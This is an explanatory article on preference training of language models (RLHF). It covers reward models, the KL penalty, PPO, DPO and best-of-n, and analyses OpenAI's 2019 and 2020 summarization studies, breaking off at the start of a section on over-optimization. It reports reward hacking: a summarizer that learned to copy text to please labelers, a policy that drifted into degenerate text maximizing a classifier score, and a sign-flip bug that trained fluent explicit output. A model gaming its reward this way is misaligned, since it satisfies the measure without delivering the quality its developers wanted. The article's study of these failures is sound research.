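# Where the gains from training language models on human preferences come from

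## How preference training works and how its gains are measured

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of several answers is better. A developer takes a model that can already answer questions, has it write two or more answers to each of many prompts, asks judges to choose the best, and trains the model to give more answers like those chosen. The method is best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT. Language models now do much of the judging, though, and some versions don't use reinforcement learning. People usually prefer the trained model's answers to those of the model it came from, sometimes by a wide margin. It is harder to tell what produces the improvement, because the procedure has several parts and developers tend to change more than one at once.

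Preference learning of this kind first succeeded in simulated environments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move virtual robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behavior. The agents learned most of the tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with these environments.

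Preference training is one of several stages in training current language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that comes after the initial text-prediction phase into supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics.

### From a base model to a reward model

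A model fresh from text prediction continues text, and continuing text is a poor way to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, which received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version supplied George W. Bush and then ran on through the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with much of this. The developer shows the model example answers and trains it to imitate them, with the same next-word objective as before. The result can hold a conversation, and it usually serves as the reference model, the fixed starting point from which researchers later measure how far training has moved the policy. (The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.)

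The developer next collects comparisons by sampling answers, typically from the SFT model, and having a judge pick the better of two or the best of several. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four answers at a time, so that each prompt they read yielded more information than a single pair would. Early trials had shown that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical scores, and that choices carried almost as much information.

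Judges are too slow and too expensive to rate every answer the policy writes during training, so the developer fits a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, under which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

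P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 predicts that the judge chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the choice the judge actually made:

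loss = −log P(judge prefers the chosen answer)

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Minimizing the average loss over thousands of comparisons pushes the scores toward values that reproduce the judges' choices, including how often they disagree.

Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a 2 on another. The formula also optimistically implies that judges almost never err when the gap between two scores is large. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that they prefer the higher-scoring answer never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

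### Raising the score under a KL penalty

The developer now trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Maximizing the score without restraint would carry the policy toward text unlike anything the judges ever saw, where the learned score can go on rising after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall (over-optimization). Ziegler and colleagues, who carried the method over to language models, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Writing pi(y) for the policy's probability of answer y to a given prompt, and ref(y) for the reference model's, the penalized reward is

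R(y) = r(y) − beta · log( pi(y) / ref(y) )

Averaging that logarithm over answers drawn from the policy gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A KL of zero means the two distributions are identical. A KL of 1 nat means the policy is typically about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to produce an answer drawn from the policy. The coefficient beta sets the penalty for each nat.

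Researchers use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single answer and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because the labelers judged only style, leaving the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

One can write down exactly which policy maximizes the average penalized reward. It is

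optimal pi(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y) / beta ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that a prompt has just three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at beta = 1 | Optimum at beta = 0.5 |
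|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Mean reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

At beta = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. They turn the reference probabilities into 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives the column in the table. At these probabilities, all three answers have the same penalized reward, 1.03. For C it is 2 − log(0.53/0.20), and for A it is 0 − log(0.18/0.50). Moving probability from one answer to another therefore gains nothing, so no other policy does better. A policy that always gave answer C would earn the full reward of 2 but would be 1.61 nats from the reference model. Its penalized reward would be 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 from leaving the model unchanged.

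Returns diminish along the way. The first 0.32 nats buy 0.65 of reward, and the next 0.59 nats buy only 0.41.

Under this formula, the optimal policy only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, so an answer with reference probability zero stays at zero. This limit matters less in practice, because real language models give nearly every string some tiny probability and beta is often small. Ziegler and colleagues set beta to 0.1 for one of their summarization tasks. At that value, if one answer scores one point higher than another, its relative odds are multiplied by e to the tenth power, about 22,000.

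The optimum depends on the ratio of reward to beta. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so the beta values of two studies are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale. Even within one study, beta doesn't reliably predict the KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and for some experiments they adjusted beta continually during training to hold the KL at a target.

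### PPO, DPO and best-of-n

The formula describes the target of training, but nobody can compute it directly for a real model because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Practitioners approximate it in several ways.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for the purpose. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and each finished answer receives its penalized reward. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward, and the difference between the actual and predicted result (the advantage) determines whether the update makes the chosen words more or less likely. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, which is efficient but risks changing the policy too much, so it clips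 the objective. With the usual setting, once a word's probability has risen or fallen by 20% in the favored direction, moving it further in that round no longer improves the objective. On seven robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping limits the step from one round to the next, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model, which can grow large over many small steps.

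PPO does not always reach the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with an artificial reward, where they could estimate the best achievable reward at each KL divergence. After two million sampled continuations, as many as they used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below the best achievable, and longer training closed most of the gap. Some apparent effects of a reward model or a penalty may therefore come from stopping training early.

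Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same optimum and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = beta · log( pi(y) / ref(y) ) + beta · log Z

In the worked example at beta = 1, the logarithms for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The steps between them are exactly 1, like the steps between the rewards. The optimal policy and the reference model together thus contain the reward function, apart from a constant. That constant, beta · log Z, is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. Substituting the expression for r into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

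loss = −log σ( beta · log( pi(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − beta · log( pi(rejected) / ref(rejected) ) )

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

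PPO and DPO aim at the same optimum but are not equivalent in practice. PPO gets scores for answers the policy has just written, while DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, note that DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, but that the fixed data may limit exploration and hurt the result.

Best-of-n involves no training of the policy at all. The reference model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The cost moves to the moment of use, since every reply now takes n attempts. For an experimenter this is a helpful baseline, because whatever improvement appears must come from the reward model's ability to choose among answers the reference model already gives. The selection still defines a new distribution over answers, and its KL from the reference model has a standard formula:

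KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 4 this gives 0.64 nats, and at n = 64 it gives 3.2 nats. Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound, close to the true KL when the n samples rarely include the same answer twice. In the three-answer example, samples often repeat. The true KL there is 0.56 nats at n = 4, and it never exceeds 1.61 nats, the KL of always giving answer C. Long free-form answers seldom repeat, so the formula is usually accurate enough to place best-of-n on the same axis as PPO.

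Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n can beat the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, measured by the reward model's scores. That limit is 80% at n = 4 and over 98% at n = 64. Because the same reward model chose the answers, its scores are weak evidence of their quality, so a study of gains needs some outside measure.

### Win rates, Elo scores and benchmarks

The most common external measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. A win rate always needs a named opponent, because 60% means something different against each one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared their models' summaries with summaries written by people, while other studies use the SFT model or a competitor's product as the opponent.

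The win rate also depends on how consistent the judges are. In the worked example, judges who follow the Bradley-Terry curve would prefer the beta = 1 policy to the reference model 63% of the time. Judges who always pick the higher-reward answer, and split ties evenly, would prefer the same policy 71% of the time. Even a policy that always gave the best answer would win only 76% of the time with Bradley-Terry judges, partly because those judges sometimes pick the lower-reward answer and partly because the reference model sometimes gives the best answer too.

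To compare many models, researchers convert win rates into Elo scores, which were developed to rate chess players. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected win rate of A over B as 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo(B) − Elo(A))/400)). Equal ratings predict 50%, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%. This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 Elo points. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) fitted Elo scores to about 6,000 comparisons with the same loss it used for reward models. Only differences in Elo are meaningful, and only among models judged in the same pool.

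Benchmark scores instead measure the share of test questions a model answers correctly, or the share of its programs that run correctly. Ivison and colleagues average scores across 11 benchmarks covering skills such as reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following. Many of these can be scored without judging which response is preferable, which removes one source of bias. But an average can stay flat while one skill improves and another declines, and a model can become much more pleasant to use without getting more factual questions right.

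Absolute ratings, such as "acceptable" or "bad", are also hard to compare across long periods because raters' standards can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes that called both answers bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A developer who compared a 2023 satisfaction score with a 2024 one could therefore miss a real improvement. Win rates from side-by-side comparisons are much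 less vulnerable to this problem.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot identify a cause

If the measurement is sound and the trained model beats its starting point on 70% of prompts, the whole procedure helped, by the standard of those judges. The result does not show how much each part contributed. The model learned from the labels, received thousands of extra updates, was trained on a particular set of prompts and moved some distance from the reference model, and its answers may also have grown longer. Isolating the effect of one part requires a second run that differs only in that part.

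The parts also interact, so there may be no unique way to divide the gain among them. With an infinite beta the policy never moves, so even the best labels produce no gain, and if the labels are random, letting the policy move doesn't help and may do harm. Label noise can also have the same effect as a stronger penalty. If careful judges would choose the better answer 73% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 1 between the two answers' rewards. If careless judges choose it only 62% of the time, the learned gap is about 0.5. When every gap shrinks by half in this way, the optimum at a fixed beta is the one that careful labels would have produced at twice the beta. Rescaling the rewards to a standard spread, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes much of this effect, but a comparison of two labeling schemes that ignores it may partly measure a difference in effective penalty strength.

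Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers whose judgments trained it. A high win rate then shows that the model has learned to match those labelers' judgments, but not that the judgments reflect what the researchers wanted.

The experiments from 2019 to 2026 test these candidate sources of the gain:

- the quality of the labels, and how many there are;
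- the size of the policy and of the reward model;
- the distance the policy may move, which the KL penalty and the length of training both affect;
- fresh comparisons, meaning labels on answers from a recently trained policy instead of the starting model;
- the training algorithm, and in particular whether the policy learns from answers it has just written (on-policy training, which papers also call "online", the same word they use for fresh comparisons);
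- the prompts on which the policy practices;
- a bias in the measurement, such as a liking for long or confident answers, which would raise the win rate with no matching rise in quality.

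## OpenAI's 2019 experiments, where style improved and summaries were copied

The earliest of these experiments already raised most of the later questions. Ziegler and colleagues applied preference training to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year. Lambert credits their paper with formalizing much of the field's vocabulary. The model learned roughly what the researchers wanted on two of the four tasks they trained it on, but on the other two it learned to please the labelers in a way the researchers hadn't intended.

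The first two tasks tested style. The language model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labelers hired through Scale AI then picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The other two tasks were summarization, with up to 75 tokens per summary. One used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, in which people had summarized their own posts, and the other used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Every model that human labelers judged was the same size, so the experiments can't show how much size contributes to the gains.

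### Five thousand comparisons were enough for style

After training on 5,000 comparisons, the policy beat the reference model on 88% of excerpts for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. These figures count an excerpt as a win if most of three labelers preferred the policy's output, which makes the preference look stronger than individual votes would. If three labelers each favored the policy 78% of the time and voted independently, it would win a majority about 88% of the time.

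Increasing the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 improved the results little. Policies trained on 5,000 comparisons won 48% of the time on sentiment and 47% on descriptiveness against policies trained on 20,000. Performance fell off only below 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that style might need so little data because, as earlier work had found, a language model can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. On this view, the model already recognizes different styles and mostly learns from the labels which ones to produce.

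It did matter what the labels measured. The researchers trained another policy to maximize the score of a sentiment classifier they had built from Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human comparisons 77% of the time. Some of the sentiment-trained policy's continuations of fiction read like reviews. In a tense scene between two characters, Gunnar and Ailia, it wrote "I love this whole room."

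### Summaries that beat the human ones

For summarization, the researchers collected up to 60,000 comparisons, and the win rates were higher still. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrisome. The model, which started from plain GPT-2, had learned to copy, and 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles came word for word from the source. Labelers preferred a much simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the text. The trained model beat it only 45% of the time on Reddit posts and 40% on news articles.

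The model copied selectively. On news articles, its summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 also skipped such openings before any preference training, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copied text.

They also ran the procedure on a GPT-2 that had first undergone SFT on human-written summaries, again using 60,000 comparisons. The table compares the two runs with their starting models. "The copier" is the model that started from plain GPT-2. The copying rates are calculated from figures in OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), by the same researchers, who also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for accuracy.

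| | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate of 30, Reddit | Accurate of 30, news | Wins against the copier, Reddit | Wins against the copier, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 | 4% | 9% |
| SFT model | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 | 3% | 20% |
| Preference training from plain GPT-2 (the copier) | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 | | |
| Preference training from the SFT model | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 | 20% | 26% |
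| Human references | 1% | 3% | | | 4% | 16% |

Preference training roughly doubled copying even in the run that began from the SFT model, so the labels pushed both runs toward copying, though how far depended on the starting model. The table shows that before preference training the two models copied about equally often on Reddit, and the SFT model copied twice as much on news, so the difference didn't arise because plain GPT-2 copied more to begin with. The KL penalty may explain it, though nobody measured this. The penalty applies to the whole summary and is larger when the starting model gives that summary a low probability. The SFT model had been trained to write new sentences, so it may have given a summary made up wholly of copied sentences a very low probability, even though it copied single sentences as often. The two runs also learned from different comparisons, because the researchers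 collected labels on summaries from the model in training, so the starting model wasn't the only difference between them.

The labelers preferred the copier to the less extractive model by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. They had some reason to, since sentences copied whole from an article usually remain true, while the SFT models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining parts of sentences that didn't belong together. The copier produced 26 accurate Reddit summaries out of 30, compared with 6 for plain GPT-2. But of the models the researchers trained, the one that combined SFT with preference training scored highest on both datasets by ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words and phrases a summary shares with the human reference.

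### What the labelers rewarded

The written instructions told labelers to mark down a summary that "includes information that doesn't appear in the text," but did not mention copying. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 sometimes copied at the start, labelers following these instructions chose the copied summaries because they were accurate, and training then made copying more frequent.

Labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human reference summary on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Accuracy cannot explain this preference, because the researchers found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI thought labelers wanted to finish quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." This explanation fits the Reddit results better than the news results. In their 2020 follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues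 supervised labelers much more closely. The labelers still preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the references, for reasons the researchers accepted after checking, but copying did poorly on Reddit posts.

Two of the authors also labeled 100 comparisons from each of two tasks, to see how often they and the hired labelers picked the same answer. Each comparison offered four answers, so random choices would agree 25% of the time.

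| Agreement rate | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between authors and labelers, but the appendix, where this table comes from, gives them as the rates of agreement between two labelers. The table is the better guide because it gives the complete set of rates with margins of error. It also changes the interpretation, because it shows that on Reddit summaries labelers agreed with one another more than with the authors, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut the authors didn't use. On sentiment, labelers agreed more with the authors than with one another. This is only a hint, since the margins are wide and all 100 comparisons involved text from the starting model, which seldom copied.

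Agreement among labelers is a poor measure of label quality. Labelers agreed less on sentiment than on summaries, yet the sentiment policy turned out well. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a habit that labelers share raises their agreement while moving the reward model away from what the researchers wanted.

### Continuous labeling

For their main summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. They worried that a reward model trained only on GPT-2's original answers would give unreliable scores once the policy had changed.

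The arrangement made careless labeling harder to catch. Scale typically had about half an hour to return a label. It monitored its workers by mixing in test questions, built from the starting model's text, on which several trusted labelers had agreed. At first nobody could tell the tests from the real questions, but they became distinguishable as the policy changed, so a labeler could in principle take care only on the tests. The starting model also rarely copied, so the tests were unlikely to expose a labeler who always chose the copy. By the time Scale identified a worker who labeled poorly, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

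Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor and that collecting labels continuously had made it worse. They proposed working in batches, where they would collect labels, train the policy against a fixed reward model, then collect labels on the new policy's answers. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach in 2020. Ziegler and colleagues also thought that asking labelers to pick the best summary was too vague. A labeler choosing among four flawed summaries has to decide whether an omission is worse than an error, and people can honestly disagree about that. They proposed asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people may agree that a problem exists even if they disagree about which problem is worst.

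The evidence that fresh comparisons improved the model is mixed. They made no difference on the style tasks, where policies trained on 5,000 comparisons of the starting model's text won 50% and 48% of the time against policies trained on 5,000 fresh ones. On summaries, the model trained on fresh comparisons beat one trained on the same number of labels for GPT-2's original summaries. The paper's introduction gives the winning model's win rate on Reddit as 71%, but the results table gives 64% on Reddit and 65% on news. The researchers also noticed that the model trained without fresh comparisons often wrote inaccurate summaries.

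Even the lower figure is less convincing given how much these results varied. On Reddit, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 fresh comparisons only 40% of the time over a model trained the same way on half as many. On news, it beat the 30,000-comparison model but narrowly lost to the one trained on 15,000. More labels should not make a model worse, so differences of this size probably arise by chance between runs, and human labeling was too expensive to repeat each run several times. The labelers who judged the contest also liked copying, so they would have favored a model that copied more reliably whether or not its summaries were better. Developers tested fresh comparisons again in 2022, on general assistants.

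*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a Hugging Face reproduction of the work, also found training on summaries unstable. It closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks but struggled to reproduce the copying behavior at all. However, OpenAI's public code supported only a 124-million-parameter model and labels collected in advance, so this difficulty is weak evidence about the larger model trained on fresh comparisons.

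### What the KL penalty did

To see what the penalty contributed, the researchers removed it, so nothing kept the policy near the reference model. Trained only to maximize the review classifier's score, the policy responded to unrelated excerpts with the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly." The classifier rated the output 99.97% likely to be positive. The researchers then tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its answers. The text varied more but was still gibberish, because the bonus did not keep the policy near ordinary language.

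The penalty let the researchers plot how much reward the policy gained for each nat it moved from the reference model. In this test, described in section 1, PPO fell short of the best achievable reward until it trained for longer. The researchers used a small GPT-2 and the same classifier, and estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting those with higher scores more heavily.

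The estimate works only at modest distances. A policy 5 nats from the reference model concentrates on continuations that the reference model produces roughly once in 150 attempts, and at 15 nats it produces them roughly once in 3 million. Beyond the range they could sample, Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO's scores kept rising while the text became less natural. Allowing more movement always raised the learned reward in this test, but that doesn't show whether people would have liked the results better, because the classifier was the only judge. The researchers didn't repeat the test with human judges. Each task judged by people had a single setting: a target of 10 nats for sentiment, a target of 6 nats for descriptiveness, and a fixed beta for each kind of summary.

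How well the penalty constrained the policy also depended on details of the software. Hugging Face compared two versions of Adam, the standard routine for updating a network's weights. The versions differ in how they handle a small constant, and with the largest GPT-2, the one in the PyTorch library made larger early updates. In one run the KL climbed to 17.5, although the code was adjusting beta to keep it at 6.

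An accident showed most clearly what the reward and the KL penalty each do. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals evidently canceled for the penalty, so training still held the model to natural language while pushing it toward whatever labelers liked least. The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

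The penalty therefore kept the text readable whether the objective was good or its exact opposite, and the labels determined which one the model learned. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. They suggested giving labelers something like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull, so that they can stop training if they see it going wrong.

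## The 2020 summarization study with better labels and larger models

A year after the 2019 models had learned to copy, Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit posts and got a much better result. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons, and 61% of the time labelers preferred its summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. A model roughly ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, won 43% of the time. If these preferences followed the Bradley-Terry curve, the smaller model would beat the larger one directly about 67% of the time. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won 70% of its comparisons with the users' summaries.

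OpenAI had blamed poor labels for its disappointing summaries in 2019. In 2020, its researchers improved the labels but also changed nearly everything else, so we can't tell how much of that year's success came from better labels.

### What changed between the two studies

| | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point | Plain GPT-2 in the main runs | SFT model that imitates Reddit users' summaries |
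| Posts | TL;DR dataset | Only posts with a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens, from forums a general reader could follow |
| Longest summary allowed | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Labelers | Freelancers working through Scale AI, with about half an hour to return a label | About 80 contractors with hourly pay, training and regular feedback |
| Each label | Best of four | Better of two |
| Collection | Continuous, during training | In batches, between training runs |
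| Value function | Shares a network with the policy | Has its own network |
| Summaries sampled in PPO | 2 million | 1 million |

OpenAI's own account of the study, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes how the researchers gave labelers an onboarding process, a custom interface, a shared chat room and one-on-one video calls. Throughout the study, they monitored how often the labelers agreed with them. They paid by the hour, regardless of how many summaries a person judged, which removed the incentive to hurry. OpenAI had suspected that this incentive led labelers to prefer copied text. The researchers used a separate value network because early updates to the value function in a shared network can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining.

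Nobody ran an experiment that would separate the effect of better labels from the effects of the other changes, such as training the 6.7B model on the old labelers' choices or GPT-2 on the new labelers' choices. The other changes could account for much of the improvement. In 2019, starting from an SFT model led to far less copying, even with the old labelers judging. The number of labels is a less likely cause because it hardly changed, from at most 60,000 in 2019 to about 64,000 in 2020.

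The strength of the KL penalty may not have changed much either. Ziegler and colleagues set beta to 0.03 for Reddit summaries and rescaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The 2020 recipe used a beta of 0.05 without that rescaling. In Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction of the recipe, the rewards had standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.9, depending on model size. If those rewards were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the equivalent beta would be between 0.026 and 0.037, close to the 0.03 used in 2019. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI's own reward models may have had a different spread.

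The win rates of the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the models and judges had changed, and so had the references, since the researchers had filtered the posts. The fall from 96% against the references in 2019 to 70% in 2020 therefore doesn't mean that the method had become worse.

Comparisons within the 2020 study are safer, since labelers from the same pool judged all the models against the same kind of reference. They show that preference training as a whole beat imitation of Reddit users, even when the imitating model was much larger, but not how much the better labels added, because every preference-trained model in the study had them.

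### How much better the labels were

The labels themselves clearly improved. In 2019 a labeler and a researcher picked the same Reddit summary 38% of the time, and in 2020 they did so 77% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because chance alone produces 25% agreement on choices among four summaries and 50% on choices between two. A common correction is

corrected agreement = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

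which gives 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Neither study published corrected rates, but they follow from the published ones.

| | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler and a researcher | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |

On this scale, agreement between labelers and researchers roughly tripled, while agreement among the researchers barely changed. The second row is a rough control, because if the 2020 comparisons had simply been easier, the researchers should also have agreed with one another more often. By 2020 the labelers agreed with the researchers at least as well as the researchers agreed with one another, so there was little room left to improve on this measure.

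The correction is crude, because choosing among four summaries differs from choosing between two in more than the odds of agreeing by chance. But a different assumption leads to the same conclusion. If each judge picks the summary that made the best impression, and two judges' impressions follow correlated bell curves, then 38% agreement on choices among four corresponds to about 61% on choices between two, still far below 77%.

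A more serious limit is that the two studies measured agreement on different summaries. The 2019 rates cover only the starting model's summaries, whereas the 2020 comparisons drew on many different models. Agreement depends heavily on how close the candidates are. The largest reward model that Hugging Face trained on the 2020 data matched the labelers' choices 63% of the time on one batch of comparisons and 77% on another. Researchers also disagree when the choice is hard. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors judged the same 50 pairs of Reddit summaries and agreed on 60% of them, or only about 0.2 after correcting for chance. Agreement among OpenAI's researchers stayed nearly constant, so easier comparisons are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.17 to 0.54, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

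### Label count, model size and doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues varied some factors separately, mostly in the reward model. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and tested how well each predicted labelers' choices it had not been trained on. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

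At those rates, a developer would need about three times as many comparisons to gain as much accuracy as one doubling in model size provides. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters takes just over three doublings, which would add 5 or 6 points. The small increase in the number of labels between 2019 and 2020 would add about 0.1 points. Model size is therefore a serious alternative to label quality as an explanation for the better results, at least as far as they depended on an accurate reward model. The researchers didn't train a series of reward models on labels of increasing quality, so there is no matching figure for label quality. These figures also don't directly measure improvement in the policy, since a point of reward-model accuracy need not translate into a fixed gain in win rate.

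The return on extra comparisons also depends on what kind they are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a later project to build reward models from much larger datasets, found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial set produced almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs improved performance steadily. The rate of 1.1 points per doubling applies to the carefully supervised labels of 2020 and shouldn't be assumed for other kinds of data.

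The researchers also found that taking the majority of three labelers' choices, instead of a single choice, raised the agreement rate from 72% to 77%, but this triples the cost of each comparison. By the scaling figures above, spending the same money on three times as many comparisons would add about 1.7 points of reward-model accuracy. Agreement rate and reward-model accuracy measure different things, so these figures don't show which is the better use of the money.

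Discarding doubtful labels did not help. The researchers tried dropping comparisons in which the labeler had low confidence, and dropping the work of labelers who agreed with them less often, and neither improved the reward model. Figures from Hugging Face suggest why. They break down its largest reward model's accuracy by the confidence score that the labeler had recorded:

| Recorded confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
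|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | 80% | 72% | 67% | 59% | 58% | 66% | 70% | 77% |

Hugging Face took a score of 1 to mean very low confidence and found the high accuracy there puzzling. But the symmetry and the absence of any 5 suggest that the scale runs from certainty that one summary is better to certainty that the other is. If so, the labelers were least sure at 4 and 6, where the reward model still matched their choices 58% or 59% of the time. Those labels are noisy but contain some information, and throwing them away leaves fewer examples to learn from.

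### Human preference rose and then fell

In 2019, the only test of how reward changed with distance from the reference model used a classifier as the judge. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges instead. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, varied beta so that the policies ended at different KL divergences, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. This produced the first over-optimization curve based on human judgments of language-model output.

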